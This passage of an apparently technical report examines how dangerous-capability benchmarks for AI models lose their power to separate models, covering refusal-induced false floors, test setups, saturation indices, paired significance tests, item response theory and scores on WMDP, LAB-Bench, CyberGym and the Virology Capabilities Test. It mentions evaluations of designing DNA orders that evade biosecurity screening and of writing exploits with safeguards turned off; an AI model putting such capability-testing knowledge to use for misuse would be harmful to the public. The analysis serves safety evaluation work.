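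Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked this method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete. When they counted a run as successful only if the model passed every milestone in order, the true success rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% interval for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted any run with a correct final answer, the true rate fell outside the interval for seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success. Models often found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. In a safety test, underestimating a model's capabilities is worse than overestimating them.

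When a model fails every run at every milestone, the tester can only put an upper limit on its chance of success. Two early Gemini models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones on one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the task in one try below 1 in 2,700. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts that record could cover while keeping the overall risk of success below 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They counted each try at a single milestone as one attempt.

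The record covers at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the start, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress. The second case seems closer to hacking, where an intruder can often keep a foothold after a failed step. Both figures also depend on the model doing no better in real use than it did from the testers' prepared starting points, and the record isn't enough to confirm that.

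Phuong and colleagues' other method estimates how much help a model needs. At each step, the model proposes several actions, ranked by how likely it was to produce them, and an expert picks the first useful one. If the expert picks number i on the list, the researchers assume the model would have got past that step alone with probability 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action and 1/12 for the third. So a model whose first action was useful at all ten steps of a task would have an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates were far too low and had little correlation with the models' real success rates.

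Developers have since used a simpler version of the idea. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that every current model scored 0% on its simulated network attacks, so OpenAI also published scores for models that had received hints. In another condition, it gave the models part of the solution code. Assisted scores can distinguish between models that all fail without help, but nobody has a reliable way to convert them into unaided success rates.

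### False floors

Sometimes a model scores zero on a task it could do, most obviously when it refuses. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests asks a model to design sequences that evade the screening. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the version OpenAI planned to release refused the task outright, while a version that doesn't refuse set a new record on it.

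OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score for the model on ExploitBench with production safeguards turned off, but the public version refuses to write exploits of this kind. An outside tester with access only to the public version might well record a score near zero. Comparing that score with a less guarded model's would then measure the safeguards more than the ability to write exploits.

Refusals are harder to spot on multiple-choice tests. A model that would score 70% by answering every question will score about 25% if it refuses nearly two-thirds of them and the marking program counts refusals as wrong. Random guessing would earn the same score on a test with four options per question. A score well below 25% is a warning sign, because random guessing should do better. Testers should report refusals separately so that readers can tell refusals from wrong answers.

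The test setup can also create a false floor. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, consists of puzzle games with no instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes an experiment with harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. On one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built using a few of the public games, so the zero was mostly a product of the setup. On another game, it scored 0.0% both times.

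OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the official setup. That setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

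According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard setup leaves out company-specific features to keep comparisons fair. That is a reasonable way to compare models under equal conditions, but a poor basis for ruling out dangerous capabilities, because someone trying to misuse a model would choose whichever setup worked best.

### How quickly models leave the floor

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. The scoring rule pushes weak results very close to zero. For each level of a game, it divides the number of moves a capable human needed by the number the model needed, and squares the result. ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human number of moves, and a model that finishes a level right at that limit gets 4% for it. The first of a game's five levels counts for only a fifteenth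 of the game's score, so a model that finished only the first level of every game, right at the limit, would score about 0.27%. The launch scores are therefore consistent with some real success on the easiest levels.

GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. In September, ARC Prize began publishing results from a second setup, the provider adapter, which lets a model use its developer's tools for tracking earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

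The choice of setup also affects what the test can distinguish. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort. Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard setup, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, where there was little room left to improve.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November, but only with the adapter. With the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Another Mowshowitz post, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives Claude Fable 5.2's standard score as 79%. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, presumably with the adapter. So Anthropic's model leads with the standard setup, and OpenAI's leads with the adapter. Neither lead is secure, because the test set has only 55 games and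 the standard error of a score near 75% could be as large as 6 points.

ARC Prize lists 15 ARC-AGI-3 results for models dated from September to mid-November 2026. Six are above 96%, seven are at about 10% or lower, and only two fall in between.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose more slowly. This benchmark gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported a best score of 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were each at about 21%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

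If all the projects were equally hard, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would be a gain of about 3.3 units of ability in the Rasch model, and another gain of that size would take the score to about 95%. Real projects vary in difficulty, so reaching 95% would probably take longer. Still, a test may near its ceiling within a few model generations of leaving its floor, as happened with a test of writing exploits for the Firefox browser.

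## How to recognise a test that no longer separates models

Published results usually give a reader a handful of scores, the number of questions and a few words about how the developer ran the test. That is enough for a rough check in four steps:

1. Compare the best score with the test's ceiling, to see whether a better model would have room to show it.
2. Compare the spread of the top scores with their noise.
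3. Look for question-level results, which record the questions each model got right, and compare the models where they differ.
4. Find a harder test of the same ability and see whether the models come out in the same order.

The hacking benchmark CyberGym is a good example because it isn't obvious whether it still separates models. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,507 tasks, each about a real past vulnerability in one of 188 software projects. The model gets the code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists five scores: 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 79.7% for Grok 4.6, 79.0% for Grok 4.5 and 78.1% for Claude Opus 4.8.

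xAI tested its own two models and, where it could, took the others' scores from their developers' system cards, because public versions may refuse such tasks. The scores therefore come from different setups, and the usual noise formulas don't allow for that. xAI also left out Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, which appear in the card's programming comparisons, so these may not have been the five best models at the time.

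### Room for a better score

There is no agreed threshold for when a score is near the ceiling. One practical approach is to estimate what a clearly better model would score.

CyberGym's ceiling is uncertain, but its quality checks allow a rough estimate. CyberGym used GPT-4.1 to filter out tasks with uninformative descriptions and reported 96% precision from a manual check of a sample of 300, so around 4% of the remaining tasks may still have a poor description. If no model can solve those, the ceiling is about 96%, which is about 12 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Under the Rasch model, with equally hard tasks, a model one unit more able than Sol would score about 91%. That lead would be six times its standard error, so CyberGym could still separate the two models. If the unsolved tasks are much harder than the rest, the lead would be smaller.

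GPQA Diamond has almost no room left to separate the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, and a model one unit more able would score about 98.6%. Even with a perfect answer key, that 2.3-point lead would be only 1.5 times its standard error.

### The spread of the top scores

On 1,507 independent tasks, each CyberGym score has a standard error of about 1 point. First and fifth place are 5.5 points apart, which is 3.8 times the standard error of the difference. The usual cut-off of 1.96 is too lenient here because it applies to two models chosen in advance. The highest and lowest of five equally able models tend to be further apart by luck alone than two chosen in advance, so the right cut-off is about 2.7, which the CyberGym gap also exceeds.

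No two models next to each other in the ranking have clearly different scores, though. The largest gap, between GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.6, is 2.1 points, or 1.5 standard errors. Grok 4.6 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by about one standard error. So the test separates the top of the list from the bottom, but it gives little reason to rank xAI's model above Anthropic's.

The tasks also aren't fully independent, because many come from the same project. In the worst case, a model would solve all of a project's tasks or none. If the projects were equal in size, CyberGym would then have only 188 independent questions, and the gap between first and fifth would shrink to 1.4 standard errors. The actual dependence is probably much weaker than that.

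### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues built a saturation index to compare the spread with the noise on many benchmarks at once. It uses only the best score s₁, the fifth-best score s₅ and the number of questions n. The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace n with a smaller effective size, n_eff = √n.
2. Work out the standard error of the gap: SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n_eff).
3. Divide the gap by it: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
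4. Convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1: S = exp(−R²).

A value of S near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise. Saturation is "very low" if S is below 0.01, "low" from 0.01 to 0.3, "moderate" from 0.3 to 0.7, "high" from 0.7 to 0.9 and "very high" from 0.9 up.

For CyberGym, √1,507 is about 39. The standard error of the gap becomes 8.9 points, R is 0.62 and S is 0.68, just short of "high". But that result depends heavily on the first step:

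| Setting | Effective number of questions | Standard error of the gap | R | S | Bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test size | 1,507 | 1.4 points | 3.85 | 0.0000004 | Very low |
| One question per project | 188 | 4.0 points | 1.36 | 0.16 | Low |
| Default (√n) | 39 | 8.9 points | 0.62 | 0.68 | Moderate |
| Default, but first against third | 39 | 8.8 points | 0.44 | 0.82 | High |
| Test size ignored | 1 | 55.5 points | 0.10 | 0.99 | Very high |

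The same published scores can fall into any of the five bins, depending on the settings used. Akhtar and colleagues tried all of these settings in their own sensitivity analysis, except the one with one question per project.

They chose √n over the full size n because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. They argue that the full size would have given the largest tests tiny standard errors and artificially low saturation. But a large test does measure more precisely. Using √n makes CyberGym's standard error 6.2 times as large, and the factor grows with the size of the test. Error bars do need widening, but Messing's estimate, described earlier, implies a factor of only 1.7 to 2.5. That factor would put CyberGym's S between 0.006 and 0.09, or "very low" to "low".

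Using the full test size doesn't fix the index, however, because its bins don't match statistical significance. MATH-500 is a set of 500 maths problems on which the study's top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. With the full size, R is 1.4, below the cut-off of about 2.7, so the test can't reliably separate first from fifth. Yet S is 0.14, which counts as "low" saturation. The default setting gives a much more sensible S of 0.92. A reader is probably better off comparing R with the cut-off, using a realistic effective size.

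The index also leaves out the part of the definition of saturation that requires scores near the ceiling, so it can't replace a separate check of headroom. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, which means the leading model always counts as having no headroom. On LiveBench, a regularly updated general test, the top five models were within 1.1 points of each other at around 79%. Its S is 0.99, in the "very high" bin, although Akhtar and colleagues interpret the result as stagnation.

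### What the study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 model reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and found 190 benchmarks. They kept text-only tests with clear scoring, public leaderboards and regular use, and added others to fill gaps, such as tests in more languages. Twenty-three researchers then recorded the properties of these 60 benchmarks, including their age, size, format and known faults.

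Saturation was high or very high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. The paper's examples use models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, so the count is already about a year old.

Older tests were somewhat more saturated. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of tests up to two years old and 54.5% of those over five years old. This trend wasn't statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors when the researchers analysed all the properties together. Repeated optimisation against a fixed test would explain the age effect, though the study can't establish the cause.

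Larger tests had lower saturation, but part of this effect comes from how the index is calculated. Quadrupling the number of questions doubles the effective size, which lowers an S of 0.70 to 0.49 even if every score stays the same. Larger tests are still better at separating models because they have less noise, but the study isn't independent evidence of how much better.

Several features that people expect to affect saturation made no detectable difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as tests with fixed options. Multilingual tests looked more resistant, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Once the researchers allowed for age, how often a test was cited or appeared in developers' reports didn't predict saturation either.

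The finding that private test sets don't protect against saturation has attracted the most attention, but the evidence for it is weak. Akhtar and colleagues' conference slides list this protection among the myths to bust, yet only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if all 29 saturated tests had been public, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.11, meaning that a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 11% of the time. A simple comparison of saturated and unsaturated tests therefore couldn't have detected even complete protection. The paper's advice not to rely on secrecy alone is reasonable, but the data don't show that secrecy is useless.

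The number of saturated tests is also uncertain because it depends on how saturation is calculated. When the researchers used the full test size instead of its square root, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same bin. Ignoring test size kept 23.3% in place, and using the top three models instead of five kept 48.3%. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation was much more stable, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92. The study is therefore a decent guide to which tests are more saturated than others, but not a reliable one for deciding whether a particular test counts as saturated.

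### Comparing models question by question

Two models' total scores don't reveal whether they failed the same questions. Suppose that models A and B answer the same 1,273 questions, as many as in WMDP's biology section, and A gets 12 more right. Here are two ways that could happen:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,100 | 1,145 |
| Only A right | 60 | 15 |
| Only B right | 48 | 3 |
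| Both wrong | 65 | 110 |
| Scores of A and B | 91.1% and 90.2% | 91.1% and 90.2% |
| p-value | 0.29 | 0.008 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally able, each is equally likely to win any of these questions, and the difference between their wins will typically be about the square root of the number of questions. This difference is about 10 in the first case, so a lead of 12 is unremarkable. In the second case it is about 4, so a lead of 12 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

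*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) describes two methods that disagree on nine of 20 problems, with one method winning eight of the nine. Nine flips of a fair coin give eight or nine heads in 10 of the 512 possible sequences. Doubling that to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives an exact p-value of 0.039.

Without question-level results, the two cases in the table look identical. The unpaired formula puts A's lead at 0.8 standard errors in both, so the real difference in the second goes undetected. The correlation between the models' marks is 0.5 in the first case and 0.92 in the second. Both values are realistic. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found correlations from 0.45 to 0.99 between models ranked next to each other in the top ten of a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder version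 of MMLU with 12,032 questions.

Kotawala calculated how many questions would give an 80% chance of detecting gaps of the size observed. Second and third place were 1.73 points apart, and detecting that gap would have taken 778 questions. Fifth and sixth were slightly further apart, at 1.88 points, but detecting their gap would have taken 5,786 questions because the two models' results were much less correlated. Allowing for similarities among questions on the same subject raised that to 39,009, over three times the size of the test. By this standard, MMLU-Pro was too small to detect the gap between four of the nine neighbouring pairs, or six after the adjustment for subjects.

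On four other tests, with five small open models, every gap of 2 points or less failed Kotawala's standard and every gap above 5 points met it. The standard is stricter than ordinary significance, since it requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Failing it doesn't mean that two models are equal. Even with the ordinary cut-off of 0.05, the result can depend on the version of the statistical test. Two of the models were 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and the p-value was 0.049 with one version of McNemar's test and 0.054 with another.

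Even when scores are low, a test can separate some developers' models and not others. *DRBENCHER* (2026) tests whether AI agents can look up facts and do calculations with them. On 268 shared questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1%, Gemini Flash 18.4% and GPT-5.2 10.6%. The difference between Opus and Gemini Flash was not significant (McNemar's test, p = 0.24), but the difference between Opus and GPT-5.2 was (p < 0.001).

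*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error of the gap between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score, as it would be if the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.5. When only total scores are public, the standard error of one score can therefore serve as a rough estimate of the standard error of the gap. By this rule, first and fifth place on CyberGym are more than five standard errors apart, and GPT-5.5 is about two ahead of Grok 4.6. The setups differed, which is a good reason not to give the second figure much weight.

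Wang also separated the luck in which questions a test includes from the luck in a model's answers, since a model may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging many runs of each question reduces only the second kind, but that was usually the larger. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models scoring around 50% need to be about 11 points apart to differ significantly in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduces that to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. The number of times the developer ran each question therefore matters. Error bars calculated only from repeated runs are too narrow, because they leave out the luck in the choice of questions.

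Most system cards don't include the data needed for these checks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing question-level results should become a norm, and points out that every benchmark run already produces them. Miller asks only that anyone comparing models publish the pairwise differences, their standard errors and the correlations between scores.

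Miller's version would suit dangerous-capability tests, because it doesn't require publishing the questions. McNemar's test needs just two counts for each pair of models, the number of questions only the first got right and the number only the second got right. Someone would still have to run both companies' models on the same questions, or the companies would have to exchange results privately.

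### Checking the order against a harder test

If two models are level on an easy test and far apart on a harder test of the same ability, the easy test has probably stopped separating them. For example, the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues found that, after corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost level on PHYBench but far apart on the harder CritPt. If the models are level on both tests, and the harder test is precise and their scores on it are well above its floor, they may really be about equal.

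The comparison is only useful if the harder test can separate the models. On CyberGym, Grok 4.6 beat Grok 4.5 by 0.7 points, which is well within the noise. xAI also ran both models on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit real flaws in web applications, and Grok 4.6 scored 39.8% against 35.2%. CVE-Bench has only 40 tasks, so the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, more than twice the gap. Grok 4.6's lead on both tests is weak confirmation that it is better, because two noisy comparisons between equal models will agree on the order half the time.

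The two tests also have to measure the same ability. On SecureCodeReview, xAI's internal test of repairing security flaws, GPT-5.5 led with 64.1%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 58.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol with 57.5% and Grok 4.5 with 49.4%. Sol had ranked first on CyberGym. The card doesn't give the number of tasks, so Sol's drop to third could be noise. It could also mean that Sol is better at attacking software than at repairing it, so the drop isn't good evidence that the CyberGym ranking is wrong.

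*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), from a team that overlaps with CyberGym's, is a closer match. It uses 920 real vulnerabilities from 139 projects and covers finding a flaw, proving that it exists and repairing it, whereas CyberGym's main task starts with a description of the flaw. Results for the same five models, with the discovery stage reported separately, would be a much better check on CyberGym's ranking than anything in xAI's card.

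### Where a test is informative

Item response models can show the whole range of ability over which a test is useful. The Rasch model lets questions differ only in difficulty. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination value a for each question, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the question's difficulty b:

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

At ability θ, each question contributes a²P(1 − P) of information, which is largest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly. The sum of these contributions is the test information, I(θ), and the uncertainty about a model's ability is 1/√I(θ). A test information curve plots I(θ) against ability.

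Take an invented test with 150 questions of difficulty 0 and 50 of difficulty 3, all with a discrimination of 1:

| Ability | Expected score | Test information | Uncertainty about ability | Smallest significant gap in ability | Share of information from the 50 hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 39.8 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 6% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 29.8 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 3 | 84% | 19.3 | 0.23 | 0.6 | 65% |
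| 5 | 97% | 6.2 | 0.40 | 1.1 | 84% |
| 7 | 99.5% | 1.0 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 87% |

This test works well up to an ability of about 3. At an ability of 5, an unpaired comparison can separate two models only if they differ by more than one unit, and the 150 easier questions add almost no information for telling them apart. A reader with the curve and a rough estimate of the models' abilities could see this before the models' scores bunch together.

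Researchers have begun to fit item response models to AI benchmarks. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) fitted one to HellaSwag and calculated how much information each question gives about a half-trained model. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models on eight tests of safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and answering truthfully. Discrimination, or how sharply a question separates models, varied about tenfold within each test, so the number of questions is only a rough guide to how well a test separates models.

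*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) found that on two of its safety tests, models answered most questions safely most of the time. Information was concentrated in a few questions with high discrimination and a difficulty close to the typical model's ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* suggests comparing tests of different lengths by averaging the information per question over a chosen range of ability. For comparisons between leading developers, that would be the range of their best models.

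The curve is least reliable in that range. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the estimated information of many questions fell almost to zero at the extremes of ability. Part of this drop came from treating each question's estimated difficulty as exact, and it largely disappeared when the researchers averaged over the plausible difficulties. The two methods could also identify different questions as the most informative.

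Fitting the statistical model takes results from many test-takers, but there are only a few leading AI models at any time. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their AI models into two halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating questions, and checked those questions on the other half. On one test, the questions kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Wang adds that a few questions can't give a reliable signal when a model's answers vary a lot between runs.

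The standard statistical models also assume that all the questions measure one ability. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that even in the two-parameter model, an AI model with higher overall ability has a better predicted chance on every question. The paper tries an extension that places each AI model and each question on a map and uses the distance between them to adjust the chance of success, so two AI models with the same overall ability can be good at different things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation in their models' results across the eight tests, compared with 77% for three factors. If the same is true of hacking, a single curve for CyberGym could hide real differences between AI models that are better at different kinds of flaws.

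## Tests of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is one of the most common public tests of hazardous knowledge. Its makers wanted to measure what models know and to help researchers test unlearning, the removal of knowledge from a model after training. *The WMDP Benchmark* describes the launch version of March 2024, which had 4,157 four-option questions: 1,520 on biology, 412 on chemistry and 2,225 on cybersecurity.

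A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions cover related or prerequisite knowledge instead. The makers withheld 122 biology questions that they considered too sensitive to publish and used them to check the public set. Two open models scored about the same on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a fair substitute for the private ones.

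Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored 65.5% on biology and 42.9% on cybersecurity, and Yi-34B scored 76.3% and 45.8%. Unlearning lowered all four scores to between 25% and 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. High starting scores are not a problem for this kind of experiment, since they leave more knowledge to remove, but they are a problem when people use the test to compare leading models.

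xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists human expert baselines of 61% for the biology part and 43% for chemistry, with none for cybersecurity. Zephyr was a small model even in 2024, and it was already above the biology baseline. Beating the experts on WMDP has therefore never been much of an achievement.

### WMDP scores since 2024

xAI has published WMDP scores for at least four models, starting with xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). The table combines them with the launch scores and with Meta's tests of three open models, which came up earlier.

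| Published | Model (developer) | Tested by | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Zephyr-7B (Hugging Face) | WMDP's makers | 65.5% | – | 42.9% |
| March 2024 | Yi-34B (01.AI) | WMDP's makers | 76.3% | – | 45.8% |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | xAI | 87% | 83% | 79% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1 (xAI) | xAI | 87% | 84% | 84% |
| 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Meta | 86.4% | – | – |
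| 2026 | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Meta | 86.3% | – | – |
| 2026 | Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | Meta | 83.2% | – | – |
| July 2026 | Grok 4.5 (xAI) | xAI | 90.9% | 87.3% | 83.2% |
| August 2026 | Grok 4.6 (xAI) | xAI | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% |

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gave only the biology and chemistry scores, so the cybersecurity score for Grok 4.5 comes from the card for Grok 4.6.

On biology, every model since 2025 is between 83% and 91%. The test can still detect about a year of progress at xAI, because Grok 4.5's lead over Grok 4 is roughly three standard errors. Telling Grok 4.5 from Grok 4.6 is another matter:

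| Part | Questions | Change from Grok 4.5 to 4.6 | Standard error of the change | Change divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,273 | −0.9 points | 1.2 points | 0.8 |
| Chemistry | 408 | −2.0 points | 2.4 points | 0.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 2,225 | +6.9 points | 1.0 points | 6.8 |

The biology and chemistry question counts are the later ones that Ho and Berg give, and the cybersecurity count is from the launch version. If the cybersecurity part had since shrunk to 1,000 questions, the gain would still be 4.6 standard errors.

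The published scores are not good evidence that Grok 4.6 has less knowledge of biology or chemistry than Grok 4.5, but they show a real gain on the cybersecurity questions. A question-by-question comparison could change the biology result. If the correlation between the two models' marks were 0.9, the drop in the biology score would be 2.4 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

The cybersecurity part may have stayed useful for longer because it tests more than recall. Almost half of the launch questions ask about assembly code, program functions or captured network traffic, which a model has to read to answer. Developers have put a lot of work into their models' programming ability, which should help with these questions. With Grok 4.6's score of 90.1%, the cybersecurity part is now about as close to saturation as the biology part.

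Whether the biology part is saturated depends on its ceiling, the highest score a model could be expected to get given the errors in the answer key. With a perfect key, a model one unit more able than Grok 4.5 in the Rasch model would score about 96%, and the difference would be easy to detect. But if about 6.5% of the keyed answers were wrong, as in MMLU, the ceiling would be around 93.5%. A model that knew everything would then lead Grok 4.5 by only 2.6 points, or about 2.5 standard errors. The second case seems more realistic for a large set of specialist questions, though this is a guess. The questions have also been public since 2024, so contamination may have raised some of the recent scores.

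### Answering WMDP from the options alone

Part of a WMDP biology score comes from the wording of the answer options. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text filtered to remove dual-use biology, and they needed a test that would show whether the knowledge was really missing. They found that WMDP was easy to game, because always picking the longest option scores 46%.

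When three models were given the four options without the question, Llama 3.3 70B picked the right one 54.7% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B 50.1%. Contamination probably doesn't explain Llama 3.3's score, because the model's reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023, before WMDP came out.

All three models were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.8%. If they had guessed independently at their individual success rates, all three would have been right on about 180, so they probably used the same clues. Some of the clues may be legitimate, since knowledge of virology is sometimes enough to tell that only one of four statements is true, whatever the question was.

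O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust subset. Their model trained on unfiltered text scored 52.8% on the full test and 43.2% on the subset. After the usual correction for guessing, the model's estimated knowledge of the material is 37% based on the full test and 24% based on the subset.

They also made a version with 1,076 questions that never shows the model the answer options together. It scores each option separately by the probability the model assigns to it. The models trained on filtered text did no better than chance on this version.

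The subset matters less for comparing the leading models. If Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both got all 405 removed questions right, they would score 86.6% and 85.4% on the remaining 868. That leaves more headroom, but having fewer questions also increases the noise, so the gap would still be about 0.8 standard errors.

### LAB-Bench, ProtocolQA and BixBench

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers the everyday work of a biologist. Its parts include ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures that have gone wrong), FigQA (reading figures from papers) and CloningScenarios (planning the steps of genetic cloning).

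Ho and Berg described LAB-Bench as largely saturated in June 2025. Five months later, xAI published scores that fit this description for one part but not for the others:

| Part of LAB-Bench | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 76% | 79% | 79% |
| CloningScenarios | 45% | 46% | 60% |
| FigQA | 29% | 34% | 77% |

xAI's models may simply have been weak at reading images, in which case other developers' models could have been much closer to the ceiling on FigQA. But a summary judgement on a whole suite can hide a lot.

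In 2026, xAI switched to a combined score for LAB-Bench's practical questions on protocols, sequences and cloning. Grok 4.5 scored 71.1% and Grok 4.6 scored 80.7%. This rise is statistically significant if the set has at least about 150 questions, but the model card doesn't give the number of questions.

xAI also uses an open-ended ProtocolQA, in which the model has to name the most important mistake in a protocol without seeing any options. Here Grok 4.6 did worse, with 79.6% against 87.0% for Grok 4.5. These scores are exactly what 86 and 94 correct answers out of 108 would give, and OpenAI's test of faulty protocols, described earlier, has 108 questions. On a test of that size, a drop of eight questions is only about 1.5 standard errors. Both models are well above the 54% that OpenAI took as its indicative threshold from PhD scientists, if xAI is using the same questions and a similar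 way of marking.

BixBench tests computational biology, and xAI lets the model use analysis tools. Both Grok models scored 93.8%, so the test looks close to saturated for xAI's models.

xAI writes that Grok 4.6 improved on Grok 4.5 in general biological knowledge. The combined LAB-Bench score supports this, BixBench is neutral and ProtocolQA points the other way. That is weak evidence for a general improvement, and the LAB-Bench rise may reflect better reasoning about sequences instead of wider knowledge.

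There is also some doubt about what ProtocolQA measures. Its makers inserted errors into published protocols, and Ho and Berg question how closely these errors resemble those people make in real laboratories. They add that an attacker could just look up the correct protocol.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is harder to answer from textbooks. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image.

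The expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave each of them only questions that matched their own specialities. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%.

This is partly because a list of statements counts as correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If errors were independent, an expert who judged 80% of statements correctly would get a list of seven right only 21% of the time, and a model would need to judge about 92% correctly to score 56%. The answer key also reflects a consensus among several virologists, which SecureBio suggests individual experts are worse at identifying than models trained on the whole field's literature.

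Anthropic called VCT saturated in its system card for Claude Opus 4 because models had outscored the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake. The best score at the time was 43.8%, which could have been the highest achievable score only if more than half of the answer key was unusable.

Later results support Ho and Berg. SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% in SecureBio's summer test, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored about 56%. The ceiling is probably somewhat below 100%, because SecureBio noticed cases where models consistently disagree with the answer key, but nothing suggests it's near 56%.

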